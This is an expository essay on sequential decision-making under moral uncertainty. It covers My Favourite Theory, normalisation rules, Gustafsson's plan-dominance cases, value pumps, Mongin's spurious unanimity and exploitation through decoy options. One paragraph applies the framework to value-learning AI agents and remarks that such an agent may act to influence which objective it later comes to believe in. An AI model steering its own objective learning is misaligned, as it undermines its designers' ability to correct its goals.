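# Sequential choice under moral uncertainty and the exploitation of agents that are still learning their objectives

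## Moral uncertainty, plans and dominance

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is valuable or right that would remain even if one knew all the relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the case of Alice, who has £20 and knows exactly what it can buy: a meal out, or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She does not know whether she must give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Catholic theologians were already debating such cases in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the question drew sustained attention again only after Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* appeared in 2000. Much of the discussion since then concerns a single choice, but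 people choose repeatedly and change their minds about morality in between. Choices that each look reasonable can add up to a course of action that is worse, according to every moral theory they take seriously, than another they could have followed.

A donor will make one gift in January and another in December. She is unsure between total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. Between the two gifts she will read a new argument in population ethics, and she does not know which theory it will move her towards. Three clinics in a poor region need money. One treats infertility, one offers family planning and one relieves chronic pain. We assume that children born in the region would have lives worth living but below the world average, and we ignore all other effects. Extra births then raise the total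 and lower the average, fewer births do the reverse, and pain relief raises both. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar donor, whose two theories disagree only about which charity to support, and considers the proposal that she divide her earnings between the causes. The donor here must give each gift to a single clinic.

Her candidate theories are the theories of value she thinks may be correct. Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. In January, she has a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism and 0.4 in average utilitarianism. Suppose that making no gift has a value of zero, that the value of two gifts is the sum of their separate values, and that each gift has the following value on each theory.

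| Gift | Total utilitarianism | Average utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility treatment | 4 | −4 |
| Family planning | −4 | 4 |
| Pain relief | 3 | 3 |

Each column is an interval scale, so differences within it are meaningful, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. On total utilitarianism, the step from family planning up to pain relief is seven times as large as the step from pain relief up to infertility treatment, and that ratio stays the same if the zero or unit changes. In MacAskill and colleagues' formal definition, if a function CW represents a theory's values, then so does k·CW + c for any positive k and any c. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Many moral theories don't provide an interval scale. Some only rank options, and some leave pairs of options unranked. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate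 it, without any evident measure of how wrong a violation is. Assuming interval scales is therefore an idealisation, though a common one in work on sequences of choices.

### The exchange-rate problem

The table doesn't specify how much a unit in the left column counts against a unit in the right. Setting this exchange rate requires what philosophers call an "intertheoretic comparison". Suppose the donor weights each theory's values by her credence in it and adds them up. If one unit of average utilitarianism counts the same as one unit of total utilitarianism, infertility treatment scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 and pain relief scores 3, so she should fund pain relief in January. If a unit of average utilitarianism counts for only a tenth as much, and her credences and both theories stay the same, infertility treatment scores 2.24 and pain relief 1.92, so she should fund infertility treatment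 instead.

It is hard to see what could determine the right exchange rate between total and average utilitarianism. Adding one unit to one person's well-being adds one unit to the total, but in a world of eight billion people it adds only one eight-billionth of a unit to the average. If we equate a unit of average well-being with a unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism therefore counts for almost nothing in most choices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls that equation implausible and finds every other rate between the two theories arbitrary as well. He also points out that exchange rates don't require a master scale of moral value, since currencies have exchange rates without a world currency. The problem is that nothing makes one rate between moral theories less arbitrary than another.

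Some pairs of theories are easier to compare. If one holds that only welfare has value and another holds that welfare and beauty both do, it seems natural to count a unit of welfare equally on both. This doesn't obviously help us compare a utilitarian theory with a Kantian one.

### Rules for a single choice

Philosophers have proposed rules that need an exchange rate, rules that construct one from the available options, and rules that don't use one. The table below states the main rules as the agent would apply them to its current options, and lists the gift each would recommend to the donor in January. The bargaining entry follows *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, 2023), which models the decision as a negotiation among parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory.

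| Rule | Statement | January gift |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Do what the theory with the highest credence permits. | Infertility treatment |
| My Favourite Option | Choose the option most likely to be right. | Infertility treatment |
| Borda rule | On each theory, score an option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it; weight the scores by credence and add. | Infertility treatment |
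| Range normalisation | Rescale the theories so that the best and worst options are equally far apart on each; then maximise expected value. | Pain relief |
| Variance normalisation | Rescale the theories so that the options' values have the same variance on each; then maximise expected value. | Pain relief |
| Maximising expected value across theories | Weight each theory's values by credence and exchange rate, and choose the highest sum. | Depends on the rate |
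| Bargaining | Choose the compromise that the theories would reach as negotiating parties. | Pain relief, if failure to agree means no gift |

The first three rules pass over pain relief because they ignore how large the differences are. Pain relief is certain not to be the best gift, since each theory ranks something above it, but it falls short by only one unit on the theory the donor favours and avoids a large loss on the other. Frank Jackson's example of a doctor has the same structure, with uncertainty about facts instead of morals. She can prescribe a drug that will partly relieve a skin complaint, or gamble on one of two others, one of which would cure it completely while the other would kill the patient. She ought to prescribe the first drug, although it is the only one certain not to be the best. Defenders of My Favourite Theory can answer that the comparison begs the question, because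 the doctor weighs outcomes on one scale of value and the donor has two.

Some philosophers reject the search for such rules. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold, in somewhat different versions, that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and on her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her credences in moral theories. Weatherson objects that acting on those credences shows a fetish for rightness itself rather than concern for the things that matter. Harman argues that if moral beliefs settled what one ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. Hedden considers the exchange-rate problem insoluble. One reply is that nobody can simply look up the moral truth, and that a person who does what she believes to be right deserves some credit. Podgorski, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,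 argues instead that when an agent's moral and factual beliefs are not independent, a rule that ignores her moral beliefs will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative. Podgorski's reply seems harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on giving people credit for acting on mistaken moral beliefs.

### Trees, plans and foresight

Decision theorists draw a tree to study a sequence of choices. At a choice node the agent decides which branch to take, and at a chance node an event outside its control determines the branch. The donor's tree has a choice node in January, then the reading of the argument, then a choice node in December for each way the argument may turn out. Gustafsson calls a point like the reading a learning node, because the agent finds out something it already had credences about, and nothing random happens there.

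A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the agent may reach by following it. For example, the donor could plan to fund infertility treatment in January, then in December to fund it again if the argument favours total utilitarianism, or family planning if it favours average utilitarianism. The donor has 27 plans, since there are three clinics to choose from in January and three in December for each of the two ways the argument can go. A plan is available if the agent can follow it while intending, at each point, to carry out the rest of it.

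Backward induction is the standard way to reason through a decision tree. The agent starts at the last choices, works out what it would do there, and treats those predictions as fixed when it considers the choices before them. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates the method with a person who has cyclic preferences. He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. He holds A and knows that he will be offered up to three swaps, each only if he accepts the one before. The first is A for C, the second is C for B, and the third is B for A less a small fee. If he considers each swap on its own, he accepts all three and ends up paying for what he already had. With backward induction, he sees that he would accept the third swap, so the second offer is really a choice between C and A less the fee. He prefers C, so he would refuse the second swap. The first offer is then a choice between A and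 C, and he takes C and pays nothing. The book also constructs other trees in which he pays even though he reasons backwards correctly.

There are three broad ways of moving through a tree.

- **Myopic choice** treats each decision as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. A myopic donor decides on her January gift without asking what she is likely to fund in December.
- **Sophisticated choice** predicts later decisions, usually by backward induction, and picks the best option now in the light of those predictions. A sophisticated donor who foresees that her second gift would undo her first may change the first, or look for a way to tie her hands.
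- **Resolute choice** adopts a plan at the outset and keeps to it, even at a later node where some other option has come to look better. A resolute donor might settle in January on pain relief twice and make the second gift whatever she has read by then.

Homer's Ulysses is the usual example of sophistication. He predicts that the sirens' song will change what he wants, so he has himself tied to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts him with a "naïve or myopic" Ulysses, who sails unbound because the best path begins that way and assumes he will stay on it. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes naive agents from myopic ones. A naive agent compares whole plans but doesn't consider whether it will carry out the one it picks, while a myopic agent doesn't consider plans at all.

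Resolute choice conflicts with decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose now does not depend on options she can no longer reach. In December the resolute donor funds pain relief because of how her plans compared in January, when more of them were still open to her. Philosophers disagree about whether she has good reason to do so.

### Dominated plans, value pumps and exploitation

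Suppose the donor planned to fund infertility treatment in January and family planning in December, whatever the argument's conclusion. The two gifts would cancel out, giving the plan a value of 0 on each theory. Funding pain relief both times would have a value of 6 on each. The first plan is dominated, meaning that some other available plan has a higher expected value on every theory the agent credits. The definition uses expected value because a plan may call for different gifts depending on what the donor reads. To calculate it for each theory, we suppose that the theory is true and average the plan's value over the argument's possible conclusions.

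Dominance needs no exchange rate between theories, because it compares plans within each theory separately. When the donor compares 0 with 6 in the total column, she is comparing two plans on the assumption that total utilitarianism is correct. She makes the other comparison within the average column. Multiplying every value in the right-hand column by a thousand would change the figures there to 0 and 6,000 but leave the verdict the same, whereas it would change any sum taken across the two columns. This makes dominance a very useful test. A defender of My Favourite Theory can dismiss the complaint that the rule ignores high stakes, because calling the stakes higher under one theory presupposes a comparison between theories. He cannot use that reply when the rule leads to a dominated plan. Gustafsson, who had earlier defended the rule, gave it up after finding cases in which it requires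 following such a plan.

Nobody would choose the self-cancelling plan from a list, but the donor could still end up making those two gifts if she funds infertility treatment while leaning towards total utilitarianism and is then persuaded of the average view. Both theories rank the result below funding pain relief twice. That alone does not show that she followed a dominated plan, because the argument she read might have favoured total utilitarianism instead. She would then have funded infertility treatment twice, which scores 8 on total utilitarianism, compared with 6 for funding pain relief twice. A loss that appears only after a change of mind may be bad luck, so the test of dominance applies to what she could expect before she read anything.

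In a value pump, an agent follows its own decision rule at every choice and is certain to end up with an outcome that is worse, according to every moral theory it gives some credence, than another it could have had. The name comes from "money pump", the term for cases like the three swaps, where a myopic trader with circular preferences pays to get back what he started with. Such a case counts against the agent only if the agent knows the whole decision tree in advance, since even a rational agent can be outwitted by someone with better information.

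Exploitation requires a second party who uses the agent's decision rule or its way of learning to bring about such a loss. A trader who keeps collecting the fee is an exploiter, but the donor can follow a dominated plan without anyone profiting from it. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats handing an exploiter a free gain as a separate and more telling fault than making a sequence of choices whose prospect the agent prefers less than that of some alternative sequence. The reason is that even agents with impeccable preferences can make such a sequence of choices when the series of trades is infinite. That exception does not apply to the donor, whose decision tree contains only two choices.

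The same structure describes some artificial agents. A value-learning agent is uncertain which objective is correct and revises that belief while it acts. Its candidate theories are reward functions, which assign numbers to what happens, and its plans are what reinforcement learning calls policies. The exchange-rate problem carries over too. If a designer doubles every number in a reward function, an agent certain of that function behaves as before, but an agent that gives it a credence of 0.4 and maximises the credence-weighted sum of the rewards may behave differently. Harman's worry about excuses has no obvious counterpart here, because no one is asking whether the machine is to blame. However, such an agent may be able to act in ways that affect which objective it later comes to believe in.

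## Following the most credible theory as moral evidence arrives

Someone who always follows the same moral theory is as consistent as that theory is. My Favourite Theory, however, tells her to switch theories whenever her credences change and a rival overtakes the one she has been following. Such switches produce the dominated plans that led Gustafsson to abandon the rule, which had once looked like the safest for sequential choice. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argued that it prescribes consistent choices over time without an exchange rate between theories, whereas its main rivals either need one or lead to moral versions of the money pump.

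### Two possible choices and one piece of news

In Gustafsson's Case Two, the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. She knows from reliable sources that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, and she thinks it equally likely to be either. Reading the paper will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + ε and lower her credence in the other to 1/2 − ε, where 0 < ε < 1/4, so she will end up less than 75 per cent sure of either theory. She will then choose between two options, "up" and "down", whose values depend on which theory the paper supported.

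| Node | Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (paper supports T1) | Up | 5 | 1 |
| *a* | Down | 4 | 4 |
| *b* (paper supports T2) | Up | 1 | 5 |
| *b* | Down | 4 | 4 |

At either node, going up is one unit better than going down according to the theory she favours at that point, and three units worse according to the other. The three-unit loss doesn't count under My Favourite Theory, so she goes up at both nodes. Gustafsson calls this the Up-Up Plan and compares it with the Down-Down Plan, which is to go down at both nodes whatever the paper supports.

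To evaluate the plans before she reads the paper, we need to know how likely she is to reach node *a* if T1 is true. It is tempting to answer 1/2, because she thinks the two kinds of news equally likely. But she is going to treat the argument as evidence for T1, which makes sense only if she is more likely to come across it when T1 is true. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(supports T1 | T1) = P(T1 | supports T1) × P(supports T1) ÷ P(T1) = (1/2 + ε) × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2 + ε.

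That leaves a probability of 1/2 − ε that the paper supports T2 even though T1 is true. The expected value of Up-Up on T1 is therefore

(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε.

Down-Down has a value of 4 on T1. The case is symmetrical, so the figures for T2 are the same, although equal figures don't show equal value across the two theories without an exchange rate. When ε is below 1/4, Up-Up's value of 3 + 4ε is below 4 on both theories, so Down-Down dominates Up-Up.

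Suppose ε is 0.1, so the paper will raise her confidence in one of the theories from 50 to 60 per cent. She has four plans.

| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up at *a*, up at *b* | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Up at *a*, down at *b* | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Down at *a*, up at *b* | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down at both | 4 | 4 |

The second plan is the best on T1 and the third is the best on T2, so an agent who followed either theory throughout would never choose the first. My Favourite Theory produces the first plan by taking the choice at node *a* from T1's best plan and the choice at node *b* from T2's. If T1 is true, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of gaining one unit at node *a* and a 40 per cent chance of losing three at node *b*. If T2 is true, she faces the same gamble with the nodes reversed.

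The upper limit on ε matters because if the paper were going to leave her 80 per cent sure, Up-Up would have an expected value of 4.2 on each theory, and she would do better to follow whichever theory the paper supported. In general, Up-Up is dominated when the odds that the paper supports the true theory are lower than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. That ratio is 3 to 1 here, which corresponds to a credence of 3/4. With a possible loss of 99 units for a gain of one, even 98 per cent confidence would be too little. The problem in Case Two is that My Favourite Theory lets a slight shift in credence change a choice as completely as a decisive one would, so the case doesn't count against changing one's mind about morality.

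Up-Up is not a value pump, because the loss on both theories exists only in expectation, before the agent reads the paper. If the paper supports T1, she ends up with an outcome worth 5 on T1, which is better than the 4 she could have had. Gustafsson and Torpman's claim that the rule avoids value pumps could therefore still be true, but avoiding them is no longer enough to show that the rule handles sequences of choices well.

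### The plan-dominance principle

Gustafsson's objection relies on the Weak Principle of Theory-Conditional Plan Dominance, which forbids an agent to follow a plan if another plan has higher expected value conditional on every theory. A stronger version also forbids a plan that does as well as another on some theories and worse on at least one. Gustafsson finds the stronger version plausible too, but his objection doesn't need it.

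In Case Two, the agent is morally uncertain about which column of the table to trust, but Down-Down ranks above Up-Up in both. It is difficult to see how this uncertainty could justify choosing Up-Up over Down-Down.

A defender might object that the agent has no decision to make before she reads the paper, so she never has a chance to choose a plan. Gustafsson answers by adding an earlier choice between this decision tree and an exact copy of it. The agent then has a decision to make at the start, and each plan that then goes up is dominated by one that then goes down.

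More elaborate versions of My Favourite Theory don't help either. Some add rules for ties, but the agent faces no ties when she chooses in Case Two. Christian Tarsney's version groups theories whose values are comparable and follows the most credible group. If T1 and T2 are not comparable, each forms its own group and the agent goes up as before. A resolute agent could adopt Down-Down in advance and keep to it, but only by setting aside the moral evidence she has just received.

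### Why rescaling doesn't help with two options

The agent also goes up at each node under My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and both normalisation rules, provided that each rule is applied only to the options available there. The table gives the scores under these rules at node *a* when ε is 0.1. Range normalisation scores each theory's better option as 1 and its worse option as 0. Variance normalisation scores them as 1 and −1, which gives each theory a variance of 1.

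| Rule | Score for up | Score for down |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Option (probability of being right) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Borda rule | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Range normalisation | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance normalisation | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Both normalisation rules selected pain relief for the donor in January, when she had three options. On each theory, pain relief was much closer to the best gift than to the worst, so it still scored well after rescaling. But with only two options, there is no intermediate option, and rescaling makes the one-unit difference on T1 and the three-unit difference on T2 the same size. The choice then depends only on credence.

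Gustafsson suspects that every rule without an exchange rate will have this problem. Without one, we can say only that two theories disagree about two options at node *a* and that one theory is slightly more credible. He finds it hard to see how a conscientious person could do anything but follow the more credible theory. If he is right, any such rule that respects decision-tree separability leads to Up-Up. This step rests on an intuition, however, and a rule could instead permit both options whenever incomparable theories disagree. That rule would allow Down-Down, but it would also allow Up-Up, so it would still violate the principle.

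### Stakes that don't depend on the news

Gustafsson's Case Four removes the connection between reading a paper about ethics and the options the agent faces afterwards. Such a connection is possible but odd, and a critic could suspect that the whole result depends on it. The agent reads the paper first, and then a random event, such as a fair coin toss, determines which of two choices she faces. If the coin lands heads, up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2. If it lands tails, up is worth 1 on T1 and 7 on T2. Down is worth 6 on both theories either way.

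There are now four nodes, one for each combination of news and coin toss. My Favourite Theory tells the agent to go up when the toss gives her the choice in which up is worth 7 on the theory she now favours, and to go down otherwise. Suppose that T1 is true. With probability 1/2 + ε the paper supports T1, and she then gets 7 on heads and 6 on tails. With probability 1/2 − ε it supports T2, and she gets 6 on heads and only 1 on tails. Her expected value on T1 is

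(1/2 + ε) × (1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 6) + (1/2 − ε) × (1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 1) = 5 + 3ε.

The plan has the same value on T2. Going down at every node has a value of 6 on both theories, so it dominates the plan whenever ε is less than 1/3. With ε = 0.1, for example, the plan's value is only 5.3. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and the two normalisation rules all lead to the same dominated plan.

The donor's choice between three clinics has the same feature without the coin toss, since her options in December are the same whatever she reads. Suppose the argument has a 70 per cent chance of supporting whichever theory is true. If it supports total utilitarianism, her credence in that theory rises from 0.6 to about 0.78, and under My Favourite Theory she funds infertility treatment. If it supports average utilitarianism, her credence in that theory rises from 0.4 to about 0.61, and she funds family planning.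 On either theory, the expected value of her December gift is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 3 for pain relief. Under the same rule she funds infertility treatment in January, so her whole plan has an expected value of 5.6 on total utilitarianism and −2.4 on average utilitarianism. Funding pain relief twice has a value of 6 on both.

My Favourite Option and the Borda rule give the donor the same plan, but the normalisation rules choose pain relief both times and avoid the loss. The case against My Favourite Theory is broader than the case against rescaling because it requires neither equal starting credences nor a link between the news and the options, and it holds in a choice where rescaling works well.

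### Conditioning on a theory or imaging on it

In all these calculations, the agent supposes that a theory is true and works out what she should then expect. She can suppose that T1 is true by conditioning on it, which means discarding every possibility in which T1 is false and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. Or she can image on T1, a method Gustafsson takes from David Lewis, by moving the probability of each possibility in which T1 is false to the closest possibility in which T1 is true.

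With ε = 0.1, the agent in Case Two gives the four combinations of true theory and news the following probabilities.

| | T1 true | T2 true |
|---|---|---|
| Paper supports T1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Paper supports T2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Conditioning on T1 leaves only the left column, where the paper supports T1 with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Imaging on T1 moves the right column's probability into the left column. If the paper's content stays fixed during the move, each row totals 0.5, so the probability that the paper supports T1 is still 0.5, as it was before she supposed T1.

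Switching to imaging does not help a defender of My Favourite Theory. When each kind of news has a probability of 1/2, Up-Up has a value of 3 on both theories regardless of ε, and Down-Down still has a value of 4. In Case Four, these values become 5 and 6. However, the choice between the two methods determines which other rules violate the plan-dominance principle.

Gustafsson uses Case Three to argue for conditioning. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a unit on T1 counts the same as a unit on T2, and supposes that the news raises the agent's credence in the theory it supports to 3/4.

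| Node | Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (news supports T1) | Up | 5 | 1 |
| *a* | Down | 2 | 6 |
| *b* (news supports T2) | Up | 1 | 5 |
| *b* | Down | 6 | 2 |

At node *a*, going up has an expected value across theories of 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, and going down has one of 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3. The figures at node *b* are the same, so maximising expected value leads to Up-Up. Conditional on either theory, Up-Up has an expected value of 4 and Down-Down has 3, but imaging on either theory reverses these values. A dominance principle that used imaging would therefore forbid Up-Up, even though it maximises expected value and even when the exchange rate is beyond dispute. Gustafsson concludes that the imaging version of the principle is implausible.

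That argument will not persuade anyone who rejects maximising expected value, but a change to Case Two makes the point without relying on that rule. Suppose ε is 1/2, so the paper is certain to support the true theory. Up-Up is then certain to lead to an outcome worth 5 on the true theory, and Down-Down to one worth 4. Imaging still gives Up-Up a value of 3 because it counts possibilities in which T1 is true and the paper supports T2, which the agent knows cannot happen.

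Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* describes a case with the same structure. An honest angel with a perfect understanding of good and bad gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. By shaking the box, she learns that it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On Theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of 1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2. Theory B reverses the two values. Heloise has a credence of 1/2 in each theory, and therefore a credence of 1/2 that the box contains an azzip. If she uses that credence, opening the box has an expected value of −0.5 on both theories, and she should leave it shut. But she knows that opening it would be good. If Theory A is true, the box contains an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it contains a buzzip, so opening it has a value of 1 whichever theory is true.

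Podgorski pairs this with a second case, in which a devil with the same knowledge promises something very bad. Heloise's credences about the theories are the same in both cases, and so are her credences about the contents of the box, so a rule that takes the two sets of credences separately must treat the two gifts alike. Podgorski proposes that an agent should work out what a theory implies using her factual credences conditional on that theory. The argument applies to more than imaging, but imaging with the contents of the box held fixed again gives −0.5 for the angel's gift.

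The same proposal leads to a revised rule, "My Favourite Conditionalized Theory", which applies the most credible theory using credences conditional on that theory. The revision makes no difference in Case Two because the agent already knows what each option will bring about when she chooses, so conditioning on the favoured theory doesn't change the values of up and down. Conditioning helps only if she evaluates the plan before the news arrives, which My Favourite Theory doesn't require.

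### Agreement for opposite reasons

No published reply to the plan-dominance argument seems to have appeared since 2022. A defender of My Favourite Theory could still question whether agreement among theories matters when it depends on conflicting probabilities. In Case Three, Up-Up does better than Down-Down on both theories only because each kind of news is more probable on the theory it supports. If we evaluated the plans on both theories using the agent's overall probability of 1/2, the ranking would reverse.

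Economists have a similar worry about groups. According to the Pareto principle, if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can share a preference for opposite reasons. In his main example, the inhabitants of a small, poor country all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring so many goods and people that it will end a traditional way of life they consider backward. Others treasure that way of life and expect so little traffic that the bridge will only make it more convenient. Mongin thinks that an international organisation deciding whether to fund the bridge should give their unanimity no weight. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, mentions people who agree to go to war when both sides are confident.

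Mongin also puts the point algebraically. One act produces outcome c if an event E occurs and outcome c′ if it does not, and another act does the reverse. Suppose one person prefers c and thinks E 75 per cent likely, while a second prefers c′ and thinks E 25 per cent likely. Each sees a 75 per cent chance of getting what they want from the first act, so both prefer it. An observer who thinks E 50 per cent likely would be indifferent between the acts, whichever person's values the observer used.

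The agreement in Case Three has this form, but the agreement in Case Two doesn't depend on differing probabilities. If we replace the conditional probabilities there with 1/2, Up-Up falls from 3.4 to 3 on each theory and Down-Down stays at 4. The conditional probabilities therefore raised the value of Up-Up, but Down-Down still dominated it. Both theories would rank Down-Down first given any shared probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the paper supports T1.

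Still, Mongin's objection covers differences in values as well as probabilities. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, while the other wants the second and puts up with the first. Mongin counts their agreement as spurious too. By that standard, the agreement in Case Two may also be spurious, because the choice at node *b* makes Up-Up worse on T1, while the choice at node *a* makes it worse on T2.

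The best reply is that all the probabilities belong to one agent. The two groups in the first bridge example disagree about how much traffic there will be, and an outside observer has to decide which group to believe. The agent in Case Two has no such conflict. She thinks the paper will probably support T1 if T1 is true and T2 if T2 is true, and those beliefs fit together in a single set of credences. Heloise should obviously open the angel's box, even though her reasons would look spurious by Mongin's standard, since the two theories rank the creatures in opposite orders and she expects a different creature under each theory.

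Differences in values don't undermine the agreement either, if the agent is certain that one of her theories is correct. Mongin's observer has no reason to think that one group of citizens has the correct values, so needs some way to arbitrate between them. The agent doesn't need to settle which theory is correct, because Up-Up had worse prospects than Down-Down whichever one is.

Mongin's other arguments against the Pareto principle also depend on having several people. One uses an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, replace it, and tell an observer whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Anyone who draws a white ball will think it is probably the only one and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white and that the total is even. Their shared opinion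 is wrong because each lacks the other's evidence, whereas the agent in Case Two can use all her evidence.

One theorem concerns people whose probabilities and values both differ. Under certain technical conditions, an observer who maximises expected utility cannot respect all their unanimous preferences without adopting one person's probabilities or one person's values outright. A single agent doesn't face this dilemma, because maximising expected value at a fixed exchange rate always satisfies the plan-dominance principle.

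The worry remains stronger for someone who doubts that any of her theories is true and thinks of them as commitments that compete to influence what she does. She cannot say that one of the columns must be right, so her position is closer to that of Mongin's observer. She would need some other reason to care that a plan does worse in every column.

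## Weighing theories afresh at each choice: cycles, rescaling and bargaining

In Case Two, the agent follows a dominated plan because a small shift in her credences changes which theory she obeys. An agent whose credences never change can do just as badly if her rule requires her to weigh the theories from scratch at every choice and consider only the options then available.

### A cycle of probable improvements

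Gustafsson and Torpman's 2014 paper defending My Favourite Theory also contains a value pump against My Favourite Option. The agent has a credence of 1/3 in each of three theories whose rankings of three options form a cycle, as in this example:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| Middle | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| Worst | a3 | a1 | a2 |

Two of the three theories rank a1 above a2, two rank a2 above a3, and two rank a3 above a1. Suppose she holds a1 and a trader offers her the same three swaps as the person with cyclic preferences: a1 for a3, then a3 for a2, then a2 for a1⁻, which is a1 with a small defect that makes it worse on every theory. Each swap has a 2/3 chance of being right, so My Favourite Option requires her to accept all three. She ends up with a1⁻ when she could have kept a1, which is better on all three theories.

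As before, the swaps exploit only a myopic agent, since a sophisticated one, who reasons backwards, stops at a3. But a different decision tree exploits the sophisticated agent too. The trader first offers her a1⁻. If she declines, she can take a2, and if she declines that as well, she chooses between a3 and a1. At the last choice she would take a3, so at the second she would be choosing between a2 and a3, and would take a2. Her first choice is therefore between a1⁻ and a2, and she takes a1⁻, although she could have had a1 by declining both offers and then choosing it.

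Agents who use other rules can be exploited in the same decision trees. With only two options, as in Case Two, the Borda rule and both normalisation rules depend on credence alone, so an agent who uses any of them accepts every swap. If she could apply My Favourite Option once to the whole list of options, she would never pick a1⁻, because no theory ranks it first. But she would then have to keep to that choice even when the trader offered her a single swap that was probably an improvement.

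Gustafsson and Torpman understandably thought My Favourite Theory was safe. If the agent's credences stay fixed and she has more credence in one theory than in any other, she follows that theory at every choice. She never gives up a1 for a1⁻, because that theory ranks a1 higher. More generally, a plan that is best on one theory cannot be worse than another plan on all of them. In the case above the three theories are tied, so she must also break the tie the same way each time. If she followed T3 for the first swap, T2 for the second and T1 for the third, she would end up with a1⁻.

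### Rescaling to fit the menu

The cycle needs three theories and uses only their rankings. Range normalisation might be less vulnerable because, with at least three options, it also takes account of how much better one option is than another. The constructed example below tests this. An agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and will choose once from each of two menus. Her credences stay the same, she knows both menus in advance, and the value of two choices is the sum of their separate values. Each pair gives an option's value on T1 and then on T2.

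| | Menu one | Menu two |
|---|---|---|
| T1's favourite | (10, 0) | (2, 0) |
| T2's favourite | (0, 2) | (0, 10) |
| Compromise | (4, 1.4) | (1.4, 4) |

Under range normalisation, T1's favourite on menu one scores 1 on T1 and 0 on T2, an average of 0.5. T2's favourite also averages 0.5. The compromise scores 0.4 on T1 and 0.7 on T2, an average of 0.55, so she takes it. Menu two is the mirror image, so she takes the compromise there too, for a total of (5.4, 5.4). Taking T1's favourite from menu one and T2's favourite from menu two would have given her (10, 10).

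No one has deceived her, and both theories rank her outcome well below one she could have had, so this is a value pump. She loses because the rule discards information about how much is at stake in each menu. On T1, menu one matters five times as much as menu two, because its options are spread over ten units instead of two. This comparison is within T1, so it needs no exchange rate between theories. But once she rescales each menu separately, a choice between 10 and 0 looks the same as a choice between 2 and 0.

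Looking ahead does not help. She can predict that she will take the compromise from menu two, but this adds 1.4 to every option on menu one according to T1 and 4 according to T2, and adding a constant to every option leaves the rescaled scores unchanged. Variance normalisation gives the same result, with average scores on menu one of about 0.08 for the compromise, −0.03 for T1's favourite and −0.05 for T2's. The Borda rule ties all three options on each menu, so it permits her to take (0, 2) and then (2, 0), for a total of only (2, 2).

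Rescaling each menu separately also lets other people influence the choice by adding options that nobody would pick. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether all sentient animals matter morally or only humans. He has applications for cash transfers to poor communities, for leaflets promoting veganism, and for eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals. A fourth applicant wants to study migraine by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly selected chemicals. Both theories rank the rat study below cash transfers, so its presence should not affect his choice. The table gives the value of each option under each theory, and the average scores after range normalisation if he has equal credence in the two theories.

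| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter | Score without rat study | Score with rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding the rat study to the applications switches Abdullah's choice from disease eradication to cash transfers. The first theory values the study at −50, which stretches that theory's range from 10 units to 70. After rescaling, the differences between the three serious applications are therefore smaller on that theory but unchanged on the other.

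The charity that distributes the cash can exploit this. Suppose there is a second round of grants in which the two theories' values are swapped, and the charity arranges for a hopeless application in each round. The charity then wins both grants, for a total of 20 on each theory. Without the hopeless applications, Abdullah would have chosen the 15-and-9 project in one round and the 9-and-15 project in the other, for a total of 24 on each theory.

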